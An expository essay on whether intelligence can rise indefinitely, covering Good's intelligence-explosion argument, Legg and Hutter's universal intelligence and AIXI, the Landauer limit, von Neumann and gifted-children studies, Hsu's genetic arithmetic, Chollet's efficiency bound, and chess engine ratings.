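# Whether intelligence can be improved indefinitely by reasoning alone, and the physical limits on intelligence

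## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Computer scientists, physicists, economists and philosophers disagree about how capable any mind, biological or artificial, could become, and about how much it could achieve by thinking alone. The subject is old, but it became practical when AI companies began using their own systems to help build the next ones. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord writes that the leading companies increasingly talk about having an AI system design and build its successor, which they both hope and fear could radically speed up progress. The practical side of the dispute is about where such a process would stop.

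### Three questions

People often answer one question about the limits of intelligence while believing they have answered another. Three need to be kept apart.

One question is whether intelligence has a ceiling, meaning a level of performance that no mind can exceed, on one task or on all of them. Ceilings on single tasks are common, and some are low. Humans can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine will ever play it better. AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, adds choosing lunch from a menu and writing down a phone number, where people already get most of the available value. Its example of a task without such a low ceiling is winning at the board game Go, and even the easy tasks could be done faster or more cheaply. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe is not evidence for the much stronger claim that there is a ceiling on all tasks together.

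Headroom is the distance between the best human intelligence and the best possible intelligence, and it could be trivial or astronomical. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond the human level and "intelligence singularity" for infinite intelligence in finite time. He expects the laws of physics to rule out anything strictly infinite, but he thinks today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would look like a singularity. A proof that intelligence is finite would therefore settle very little, because a superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, requires large but not infinite headroom.

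A second question is how much a mind at any level can achieve by reasoning alone, meaning computation on information it already holds, with no new observation, experiment or hardware. The rules of chess are in principle enough to work out the best move, but someone who knows the formula of a new drug may still have to give it to patients and wait to see its effects. Even if intelligence could rise far above the human level, reasoning alone could achieve little if progress usually requires new facts about the world. It's also possible that intelligence can rise only modestly, but that ordinary human-level thought could still work out a great deal from known facts.

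Speed complicates all three. A mind that runs a thousand times faster does a thousand years of thinking in one year. That is a large practical advantage, but the faster mind may never have a thought that the slower version couldn't eventually have. Hutter points out that if a whole simulated society sped up uniformly, its members would not notice.

### Two definitions of intelligence

Hutter and his fellow computer scientist Shane Legg gathered more than 70 definitions of intelligence before settling on their own, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they informally define it this way: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

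They then turned the sentence into mathematics. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to those actions with an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an intelligent player works that out after some rounds and changes the guess.

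The total reward in any environment can never exceed 1. Write V for the total that an agent π can expect in an environment μ, and K(μ) for the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. The agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

summed over all computable environments that satisfy the cap on rewards. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, scores very low on this measure, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue could do nothing else. A crude learner that merely keeps a table of which actions have paid off would outrank it.

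The highest score on this scale belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with experience so far, and picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general. Intelligence has a ceiling on this definition, but the ceiling follows from how the score is defined. The weights add up to no more than 1, and so do the rewards in each environment, so any agent's score must be finite. We cannot infer from this ceiling how much more an agent near the top could do in practice than an agent halfway up. Legg and Hutter don't settle where humans fall on the scale, but they suspect that the brain might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of it is specialised for processing information from the human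 senses.

Legg and Hutter also quote a shorter, everyday definition from the psychologist W. V. Bingham, who in 1937 used "intelligence" to mean an organism's ability "to solve new problems". The problems must be new because a person who has memorised the answer shows knowledge, not intelligence. (The AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 definition, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives as skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks, is similar.) Bingham's definition suits the question about reasoning alone better than Legg and Hutter's does. Their agent acts, observes and learns from the results at every step, so a high score reflects both good thinking and a steady supply of new information, and the formula doesn't separate the two.

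IQ is not useful for either purpose. An IQ score places a person within a human population, with the average set at 100 and, in the United States, a standard deviation of 15. An "IQ of 10,000" would be 660 standard deviations above the average, and there is no population to check it against.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea that machines might improve themselves far past the human level usually goes back, in these discussions, to the British statistician I. J. Good. He had the core of it in a report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959): once a machine is good enough, people can set it to designing a better one. The version everyone quotes comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Its steps are these:

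1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

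Ord notes that step 4 is only implicit in the original. Good thought this process would more likely than not start within the twentieth century. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. If humans built the first machine and it is a far better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their design for it. The same reasoning applies to the next generation, as long as being more intelligent includes being better at design. But the argument assumes, without independent support, that a better design always exists and that the improvements stay large. If each generation gains half as much as the one before, the process can run forever without the total gain ever exceeding twice the first.

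Good made the same assumption in his reply to one critic. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, then for double the cost it could probably reach ultraintelligence. He offered no evidence for this guess about how much doubling the resources would increase intelligence. He also imagined a machine improving itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment", so he was not thinking of reasoning alone.

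A more technical objection concerns the step in which one machine designs a more intelligent one. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) assumes that a machine that designs another would know the other's code and know that the other's mathematical beliefs are true. Under the paper's assumptions, no single machine can design one more intelligent than itself, though several designers working together might. This premise is strong, since developers of present-day AI systems have the code but no proof that everything the system asserts about mathematics is true, and they still build more capable systems. I would not rely on this result outside the idealised setting.

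Good claimed only that humans would be left far behind. Hutter finds the most compelling case for the stronger claim, that improvement has no limit, in a 1985 argument by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later condensed. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of research work, and computers start doing the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so speed would pass every finite value within that time.

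Ord doubts that anyone working in the field takes the prediction of infinite growth literally. He treats it as a sign that some limit missing from the model, conceptual or practical, must take over first. Growth that looks explosive would then be the early part of an S-shaped curve. He adds that the curve might flatten only after rising many orders of magnitude, in which case the explosive model would have been right about nearly everything that mattered.

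### Units, and the heat of a forgotten bit

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six orders of magnitude are a factor of a million. A joule is a unit of energy, roughly what it takes to lift a small apple by one metre. A watt is one joule per second. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, the power of a dim light bulb. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities, and anything with two distinguishable states can store one. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second.

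The Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, is the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (which converts temperature into energy), T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings and ln 2 is about 0.693.

Erasing a bit puts it into a fixed state, say 0, whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (2016) describes the resulting change in entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements are possible. The entropy of a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 is k ln 2, and erasure reduces it to k ln 1, which is zero. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the bit lost. At temperature T, this requires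 at least kT ln 2 of heat to flow into them.

Unlike erasing a bit, copying one into a blank memory need not release any heat in principle, because the two possible states remain distinct, as Lutz and Ciliberto (2015) explain in *Information*. Ordinary computer logic, however, routinely discards information. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, and there is no way to recover which. The limit on erasure applies to this loss too.

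Sergio Ciliberto's group in Lyon tested the principle on a microscopic bead in water. Two focused laser beams created two wells where the bead could sit, with the left well representing one value of a bit and the right well the other. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier between the wells, let a gentle flow push the bead to the right, and raised the barrier again, so that the bead ended up on the right wherever it had started. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) report in *Information and thermodynamics* that faster erasure released more heat, and that the average heat came down to the Landauer limit as they slowed the cycle.

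*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main objections to the principle, including the argument by the philosophers John Earman and John Norton that it relies on the second law and so cannot be used to defend that law. That dispute is about what the principle proves, and engineers can't use it to avoid the heat. If they can avoid the heat at all, it is by not erasing information. Reversible computing destroys no information, so in principle it escapes the limit. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which moving electric charge through a resistor without erasing any information dissipated much less energy than kT ln 2.

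The minimum energy needed to erase one bit is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) times the temperature times 0.693. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, that is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, which is enough to erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, or slightly fewer at body temperature. This is not a count of FLOPs, because one FLOP on ordinary hardware erases many bits. How close the brain comes to this rate is a question for biology, and we can't calculate from physical constants how much intelligence that many erasures would produce.

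People who have thought about these limits mostly take one of three positions. Some think intelligence could go far beyond the human level. AI Impacts knows of no reason to expect human brains to be near the limits of possible intelligence, and observes that machines escape constraints such as the size of the skull. Others think human intelligence is already close to the limit. Chollet compares intelligence to a ball that is already almost perfectly round, in a post that Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. A third group thinks that energy, data, experiments and construction, rather than thinking, would limit the speed of progress even for a mind far above the human level.

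## The case that human intelligence is far below what is possible

People who expect a lot of headroom above the human level often start with John von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-born mathematician who also did founding work in quantum physics, game theory and computing. The argument from his example runs as follows:

1. As far as anyone knows, von Neumann's brain had an ordinary size and ordinary power use, and his genes were nearly the same as everyone else's.
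2. He still far outperformed other experts, including some of the best physicists and mathematicians of the century.
3. So small changes to a mind can yield large gains in what it can do.
4. It would be a remarkable coincidence if one man born in Budapest in 1903 had the best possible combination of such changes.
5. So minds much better than his are possible, even without larger brains or more energy.

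The physicist Stephen Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, estimates that two people differ at about one in every 1,000 positions in the genome, while a human and a chimpanzee differ at about one in 100. Nobody measured how much power von Neumann's brain used, but healthy adult brains differ by far less than a factor of ten in both size and energy use.

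The evidence that von Neumann outperformed other experts comes mainly from those experts. *Passing of a Great Mind*, an obituary in *Life* magazine (Blair, 1957), reported that Hans Bethe, who directed theoretical physics at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, sometimes wondered whether von Neumann's mind was the sign of "a species superior to that of man". Edward Teller, the chief designer of the hydrogen bomb, joked that von Neumann was one of the rare mathematicians who could "descend to the level of the physicist". Eugene Wigner, a Nobel laureate in physics, said that none of the people he had known, including Planck, Heisenberg, Dirac and Einstein, "had a mind as quick and acute". He added that he had often said so in front of them and nobody had disputed it.

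People are generous in obituaries, but few were better placed to judge von Neumann than these witnesses, and they agree, mainly about his speed. But Wigner thought Einstein had a deeper understanding and a more original mind than von Neumann. A colleague who worked beside both men told Blair that von Neumann solved a problem right away or not at all, whereas Einstein would think about something for years.

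### How much one polymath proves

The stories about von Neumann call for more caution than the testimony. Paul Halmos, a mathematician who had been von Neumann's assistant, repeats in *The Legend of John von Neumann* (1973) the tale that von Neumann could divide eight-digit numbers in his head at the age of six, but warns that many such tales are "undocumented and unverifiable". Even the better stories are less impressive on inspection. The computer pioneer Herman Goldstine wrote that he once asked von Neumann how *A Tale of Two Cities* begins, and that von Neumann recited the first chapter for ten or fifteen minutes until Goldstine stopped him. According to the biographer Norman Macrae, von Neumann had memorized that opening years earlier to improve his English. *Life* printed another story, in which he solved in his head a problem that scientists at the RAND Corporation thought too complex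 for any existing computer. The magazine didn't say who had witnessed it, as the website Astral Codex Ten notes in its *Book Review* of a von Neumann biography.

People also choose von Neumann as their example because he is the most extreme case they can find. One such case is enough to show that such a mind can exist, but it is weaker evidence that small changes will readily produce large gains. Roughly 100 billion people have lived, and if only a handful of them were as capable, the right small changes must be rare and may take a very long search to find.

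Von Neumann's upbringing was also far from ordinary. Halmos writes that he was a banker's son who had a dedicated mathematics teacher at school and then studied under two professional mathematicians, Michael Fekete and Leopold Fejér. As an adult he worked alongside some of the best scientists alive, arrived early, stayed late, and wrote at home during the night or at dawn. This history weakens any claim that his genes explain his ability, but it does much less to weaken the argument that human intelligence is far below what is possible. If tutoring and hard work turned a good brain into von Neumann's, then a brain running on 20 watts can do far more with better training, and developers can change an AI system's training more easily than anyone can change a person's childhood.

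A more serious problem is that outstanding output may not reflect equally outstanding ability. *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, Hsu's popular article in Nautilus, describes how the Soviet physicist Lev Landau ranked theorists on a scale where each class had ten times the impact of the next. Landau put Einstein at 0.5 and, for most of his life, himself at 2.5, which makes Einstein's impact a hundred times his own. But small advantages multiply over a career. Someone who regularly finishes a proof a week before anyone else gets most of the credit, and then gets the better job and the better colleagues. One person could therefore achieve a hundred times as much as another even if they think only modestly better.

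Halmos comes closest to measuring von Neumann's advantage. Von Neumann once paused in a lecture to check whether four mathematical cases could all occur. Halmos estimates that von Neumann needed two seconds, while he and others in the audience, who had been learning the subject from von Neumann for some time, needed about ten. Halmos also writes that von Neumann's clarity of thought was "orders of magnitude greater" than most people's, but he gives no unit for clarity, and the fivefold difference in speed is less than one order of magnitude.

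Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who has argued that the brain is already close to the physical limits of energy efficiency, rejects the stronger reading of the example. He thinks von Neumann shows that a human brain can learn unusually efficient circuits for handling numbers, a skill evolution never selected for, but he sees no evidence there that a brain could be orders of magnitude more productive. Cannell seems to be right about that. The example still supports a weaker but useful claim, that a typical expert is not close to the best that a brain of human size and power can do. It doesn't show how much better than von Neumann such a brain could be.

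### Gifted children and their careers

A better test would measure ability in many children before anyone knows which will succeed, then follow them to see how they do. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has done this since the 1970s. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes more than 5,000 participants in five groups. Many took the SAT, the American college-entrance test, at 12 or 13, four or five years younger than the students it was designed for, because ordinary school tests are too easy to tell such children apart. Three of the groups had increasingly high cut-offs: 2,188 children in the top 1 in 100, 778 in the top 1 in 200, and 501 in the top 1 in 10,000.

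Twenty years later, 30 percent of those who had scored at least 500 on either the mathematical or the verbal part held a doctorate, counting degrees in law and medicine, as did 50 percent of those who had scored at least 700. The rate for the United States as a whole was 1 percent. The two cut-offs correspond to roughly the top 1 in 200 and the top 1 in 10,000, which on a bell curve are only about 1.1 standard deviations apart. (About two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) On an IQ scale, the gap would be some 17 points.

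Later follow-ups of people at the 1-in-10,000 level found somewhat lower figures but the same pattern. Vanderbilt University (2014) reported that 44 percent of one group, 142 people, had doctorates at the age of 38, and 11.3 percent had tenure, a permanent academic post. Researchers then repeated the study with 259 students from a separate talent search at Duke University. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that by the age of 40, 37 percent of them had doctorates, 7.5 percent had tenure and 9 percent held at least one patent.

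The type of degree people earn can't be the whole explanation for why high scorers achieve more, although the quality of their university may be part of it. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow followed 1,586 people from the top 1 percent for more than 25 years and compared those with the same highest degree. At each level (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), people with higher mathematics scores before age 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

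Hsu cites larger ratios from the precocious-youth study, writing in Nautilus that the top scorers within the top 1 percent were six times as likely as the lowest to have a patent and 18 times as likely to have a doctorate in science or engineering. His academic paper presents the comparison as odds ratios, which overstate the difference if read as ratios of probabilities. For example, if 2 percent of the lowest scorers had such a doctorate, an odds ratio of 18 would mean that about 27 percent of the top scorers did, which is about 13 times the rate.

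These results don't isolate raw ability. The study's founders also set out to help gifted children with faster courses, and children with higher scores may have had richer parents or more encouragement. Lubinski and Benbow stress that exceptional careers in science take interest and extraordinary commitment as well as ability. Tenured posts are also limited, so a slight edge can decide who gets one, and the rates don't measure how much better the winners think.

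Still, the results make it less plausible that there is a low ceiling where extra ability stops being useful around the top 1 percent, because achievement does not level off there. Lubinski and Benbow point out that more than a third of the range of human ability lies within that top 1 percent. However, the data extend only to about the top 1 in 10,000, so any claim about higher levels of ability is extrapolation.

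### Hsu's argument from genetic variation

Hsu argues that the world's population already carries the genetic variants for a mind far beyond any that has existed, but that no one person has ever had more than a fraction of them.

Hsu's reasoning is mostly arithmetic. Suppose 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, each by the same small amount, and their effects add up. In the simplest case, each variant is like a coin toss, with heads raising ability and tails lowering it. The average person has 5,000 heads, and the standard deviation is 50, which is half the square root of 10,000. Hsu guesses that von Neumann might have been six standard deviations above average, which in this model takes 300 extra heads. A person with all 10,000 heads would have 5,000 extra, or 100 standard deviations above average. Random mating would practically never produce such a person, because that would be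 like tossing 10,000 heads in a row.

Hsu converts this into an IQ of more than 1,000, though he doubts the scale would still mean anything at that level. The conversion is the least useful part of his argument, and the estimate of 100 standard deviations is also unreliable. He estimated the number of variants from a few thousand people, using a method whose random error was somewhat larger than the signal. He also ignored how common each variant is. Elsewhere in the paper he uses a more realistic model in which the harmful version of each gene is rare. In that model, an average person carries 1,000 harmful versions out of a possible 10,000, and someone three standard deviations above the average carries 900. Removing all 1,000 would raise intelligence by about 30 standard deviations rather than 100, which is still five times as far from the average as his guess for von Neumann.

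Selective breeding is his best evidence that traits can move this far. Breeders have selected maize for high or low oil content for more than 100 generations, and the two resulting strains now differ by some 32 times the original standard deviation. That gap combines upward and downward movement, so the upward movement alone is smaller. Farm hens lay almost one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild chickens. In both cases, breeders have clearly pushed the population far outside its original range.

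The weak point is the assumption that the effects keep adding up. In Hsu's more realistic model, nearly everyone alive carries between 850 and 1,150 harmful versions. Researchers can check that ability changes roughly linearly within that range, but the pattern could change anywhere between 850 and zero, where there is no one to test. Hsu describes the pattern of similarity among relatives as "suggesting, but not proving" that interactions between genes have small effects. *Open Problems in Human Trait Genetics* (2021), a review of the field, concludes that the question is not fully settled even for the variation among people alive today. It notes that researchers often find interactions between genes when they look for them, and that in some other species these may account for a good deal of the variation.

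The biologist PZ Myers rejects Hsu's whole argument in *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016). He objects that Hsu treats genes as knobs to be turned to the maximum, and that nobody knows what an IQ of 1,000 would be. Ten thousand variants must also have many other effects on the body. Myers compares the plan to designing a car by choosing every part for speed alone, ignoring the brakes and seats. Within the normal range this trade-off is hard to find, since people with higher scores tend to live longer and be healthier. It could still appear when thousands of variants change at once, because the body may cope well with losing one safeguard for the heart but badly with losing ten.

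These objections matter less to the claim that von Neumann was not at the limit than to Hsu's actual claim, which is that human biology allows minds as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond the average person. The first claim requires the effects to keep adding up only a little past six standard deviations, and the breeding experiments make that quite likely. Hsu's claim requires them to keep adding up to at least 12, and no one has evidence on whether they do for intelligence. Nor does anyone know how many more problems a mind could solve at 12 standard deviations than at six.

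### Evolution's constraints and the 20-watt brain

Even the best possible human genome would produce a brain that has to fit through a birth canal and run on energy from food. Machines have neither constraint, as AI Impacts notes. For most of human history, a brain that used twice the energy would have needed much more food, even during famines. A large gain in intelligence might therefore have failed to evolve because it required too much extra food.

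The short history of civilisation is another reason to doubt that human intelligence is near the maximum possible. Farming, writing and science all appeared within roughly the last 12,000 years, which is very little time for evolution to redesign a brain. If a technological civilisation requires some minimum intelligence, the first species to reach that minimum would build one before it had time to evolve much greater intelligence. On this view, humans are roughly the least intelligent species that could have built such a civilisation.

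This is a good argument against assuming that humans are special. It is a much weaker argument for large headroom, because the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation could be just below the maximum possible for any mind. Cannell accepts that humans may only have been the first species to reach that minimum, but replies that this is little evidence of where the limits of biology lie. Food scarcity can also be an argument against large headroom. It favours brains that waste no energy, so the human brain may already be hard to beat on intelligence per watt, and a machine could then surpass it mainly by using more power.

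Nothing in physics prevents an artificial mind from using thousands or millions of times as much power as a human brain, and power supplies of that size already exist. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing equipment in the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had a power capacity of 946 megawatts. That is enough for about 47 million human brains at 20 watts each.

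The 47 million is only a ratio of energy. Computer chips and brains get different amounts of useful work from a joule, and the difference could be large. We also don't know how intelligence grows with the amount of computation. It could grow so slowly that a million times the computing power brings only a modest improvement. Elephants have brains about three times as heavy as ours but have not developed science. If von Neumann's brain ran on the same 20 watts as his students' brains, watts are a poor measure of how well a mind thinks. Even 47 million people of average ability, all working on one hard theorem, might not prove it.

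Using the power well would matter at least as much as having it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the online supplement *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that machines could approach physical limits that brains are nowhere near. They point out that, even without any improvement in the quality of thinking, the laws of physics permit geniuses that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep or eat, and can copy themselves and trade experiences. They think even a small intellectual advantage can quickly compound into a large practical one.

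AI Impacts adds that artificial systems need not have the brain's memory limits, tire after a few hours or decline after a few decades, and that developers can edit and copy them. Von Neumann's life shows how much such limits matter. He supervised one doctoral thesis, had no way to pass on most of what he could do, and died at 53 with his last lectures, on computers and the brain, unfinished. If he had been a program, his colleagues could have run a thousand copies of him in 1957, and those copies could still be in use today.

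Copying a mind increases how much work it can do, but may not let it solve harder problems. A thousand identical mathematicians would get through a long list of separate problems very fast, but they could all get stuck at the same place on a problem that needs an idea none of them can have. We can therefore be confident that speed, memory and stamina would let machines accomplish more, but less sure that they would let machines think more deeply.

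Combining skills would help even if no single skill improved. No human being is the best at everything, or even competent at most things. Halmos recalls that von Neumann once had to ask what a rectangle with arrows on its sides meant, though most graduate students would have recognised it as the standard picture of a torus, the surface of a ring. AI Impacts points out that the human population as a whole can do each task as well as the best person at it, so that level of performance is physically possible on every task. A single system that matched the best specialist in every field could look for connections between fields that no one person knows well enough to see.

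## The case that reasoning has a ceiling not far above the best humans

François Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to turn limited information into new skills, and he doubts that machines will be much better at this than people. He compares intelligence to a ball that is already almost perfectly round and so can't get much rounder. He does expect machines to beat people on speed and memory. He has argued against an intelligence explosion for more than a decade, though his reasons have changed.

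### The 2017 argument from people with very high IQs

In 2012 Chollet wrote an essay called "The Singularity is not coming", which described scientific progress as linear. He returned to the subject in 2017 with "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes it at length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published that December. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.) The essay's argument runs roughly as follows:

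1. Intelligence always belongs to a particular body, environment and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days.
2. So a better brain helps only as far as its surroundings allow, just as a faster conveyor belt doesn't speed up a whole factory. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago, without writing, had little to work with.
3. If the brain were the deciding factor, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power and would solve problems that defeat everyone else. In practice, Chollet says, they don't.
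4. So an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in today's world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does.

Evidence bears most directly on step 3, and it is mixed. Among the mathematically gifted children in the previous section, higher scorers went on to earn more patents and doctorates, even within the top 1 percent. Yudkowsky relays a reply from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" But the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who agreed with parts of the essay, points to William James Sidis, an American child prodigy who achieved little as an adult. Chollet's claim that achievement doesn't rise in proportion to IQ is hard to test, because IQ only ranks people, and nobody can say what achievement in proportion to an IQ of 180 would look like.

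Yudkowsky's main objection is to step 4. He thinks humans differ too little from one another to reveal the limits of intelligence. Suppose a mental ability needs ten genetic parts, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, so evolution could hardly favour the ability. Complex mental machinery must therefore be nearly the same in everyone, and even Einstein differed only slightly from the common design. Inferring the limits of intelligence from the smartest humans would be like concluding that no human could walk on the Moon because the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

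Yudkowsky's other example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself. Within three days it was far better than any human, without studying any human games. This refutes the general rule that the best human performance marks the limit. It doesn't show that the limit is far above human level on other tasks, since a Go program can play a virtually unlimited number of games, and the rules always determine who won.

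### What Chollet thinks intelligence converts

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner acquires skill. By this definition, AlphaGo Zero's victories are weak evidence of its intelligence. If two people with equally useful background knowledge play the same number of hands of an unfamiliar card game, the one who ends up playing better is more intelligent. Developers can make a system more skilled without making it more intelligent, by building in knowledge or supplying endless practice. OpenAI Five, for example, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top professionals. Within days of the public getting access to it, weaker players found reliable ways to beat it.

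In simplified form, each task adds this much to a learner's intelligence:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet weights each task by its value and averages over a chosen range of tasks. He measures both quantities in the denominator, prior knowledge and experience, against the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the share of that program already present in the learner, and experience is the relevant new information the learner receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is how much the task demands beyond what the training examples and the learner's built-in knowledge supply.

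These definitions imply a bound. Suppose the shortest adequate program is 1,000 bits long and the learner starts with 400 of them. To end up with that program, it must get the other 600 bits from experience, however clever it is. If a slow learner has to see the same fact many times, each repetition counts toward its total, which could reach 100,000 bits. That would leave room for a hundredfold improvement. If the total were 1,100 bits, no successor could improve on it by more than 10 percent.

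In posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith reprinted on his blog Noahpinion that July, Chollet is in effect betting that humans resemble the 1,100-bit learner. He calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and says that improving it is like making a ball rounder, not a tower taller. He accepts that smart individuals are not quite at the bound, but does not estimate how far below it they are. In 2019, however, he wrote that there was no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper limit, and that people might build systems that generalise better than they do.

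The best support for the bet is how little data people need. In Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the test-taker sees an average of 3.3 worked examples of an unstated rule for transforming a coloured grid, then has to apply the rule to a new grid. He expects a typical person to solve most of these puzzles without practice. With a single example the rule would often be ambiguous to any mind, so even a smarter one couldn't manage with many fewer examples than people need.

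However, Chollet built ARC around knowledge that humans are born with, such as a sense of objects, small numbers and simple geometry. A test on which ordinary people already do well also can't measure how far a better learner would surpass them. Chollet similarly points out that IQ tests include only tasks that humans can perform.

### A best possible agent that nobody can build

A mathematical definition of intelligence can have a ceiling. AIXI, the theoretical agent from the first section, has the highest possible score under Legg and Hutter's definition. They cite a proof that it eventually performs optimally in every environment where any general agent can.

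Even AIXI would not win every time. In one example, a questioner pays $10 for each "yes" but secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes in the 13th round. An intelligent player says yes and dies, while a less intelligent one who missed the pattern may say no and live. The ceiling applies to how well an agent chooses given what it knows.

Nobody can use AIXI to work out how close humans are to that ceiling, because neither its score nor a person's can be computed. The definition also sets no limit on computing power, so even the best mind that physics allows may fall well short of AIXI. The ranking of agents can change with the reference computer used to measure programs, though Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent machines. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their reliance on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring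 the simplest explanation that fits the data. Without that principle, AIXI is the best agent only for one particular weighting of environments, and other agents would be best for other weightings.

For very simple problems, it is possible to calculate how close a learner is to the best possible. Yudkowsky's example is a coin with an unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of heads on the next toss at

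(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Laplace's rule estimates the chance that the next coin toss will be heads as the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about 67 percent. If every bias was equally likely at the start, no predictor can do better on average, so a superintelligence could only tie with this simple rule. But if the tosses keep repeating the pattern heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule will settle on a one-in-three chance of heads, while a person will soon predict nearly every toss correctly.

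A learner can therefore be at the ceiling for one class of problems and far below it for a wider class. Humans might be in the same position if there are patterns they cannot see. Chollet's 2017 essay tried to rule out this possibility with the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats chance on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the average includes worlds with no patterns at all, where a thousand heads in a row would be no evidence about the next toss. Our world does have patterns, and some methods work on far more of its problems than others.

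### Perfect play in chess

Chess has a ceiling on skill because no mind can improve on perfect play. The game has a finite number of positions, so with a rule to stop endless repetition, one could in principle work backwards from every possible ending to find the best move in each position. Nobody has done this because there are far too many positions.

Human chess players are a long way below the ceiling. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player, was rated 2804 in December 2026 and was the only person above 2800 (Sportal.bg, *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна*). The reigning world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, was rated 2710 in November (Sportal.bg, *Синдаров с рекордна преднина в ранглистата пред световния шампион*). In May, the volunteer testing group CCRL (2026) rated the program Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 for fast games of standard chess. Stockfish 18 was rated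 3829 in September for games with shuffled starting positions (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*).

A rating difference predicts the score between two players. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91 percent, and Stockfish 17.1's 988-point lead over Carlsen means about 99.7 percent. Carlsen would take one point in roughly 300 games. This is only a rough guide, because Stockfish's rating comes from games against other programs and may not be comparable to human ratings.

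The best chess programs draw most of their games against each other. *Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, January 2026) reported 27,000 games between a new version of Stockfish and other strong programs, of which 62 percent were draws. Against Reckless, Stockfish's closest rival, the figure was 69 percent. Across all the programs on CCRL's list, most of them much weaker, it was 46 percent. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, one would expect more draws near the ceiling, because the stronger player has fewer mistakes to punish.

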